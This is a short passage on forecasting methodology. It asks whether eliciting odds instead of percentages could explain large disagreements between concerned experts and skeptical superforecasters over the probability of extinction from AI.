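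Asking for odds instead of percentages sharply lowered college graduates' estimates. The same change might erase the XPT's eightfold gap on extinction, but the institute had not tried it on experts or superforecasters by September 2024. The gap in the 2023 project is much larger, with the concerned group's odds about 208 times the skeptics'. The format could explain that gap only if people who wrote 20% after a median of 31 hours on the subject believed something closer to 0.1%.
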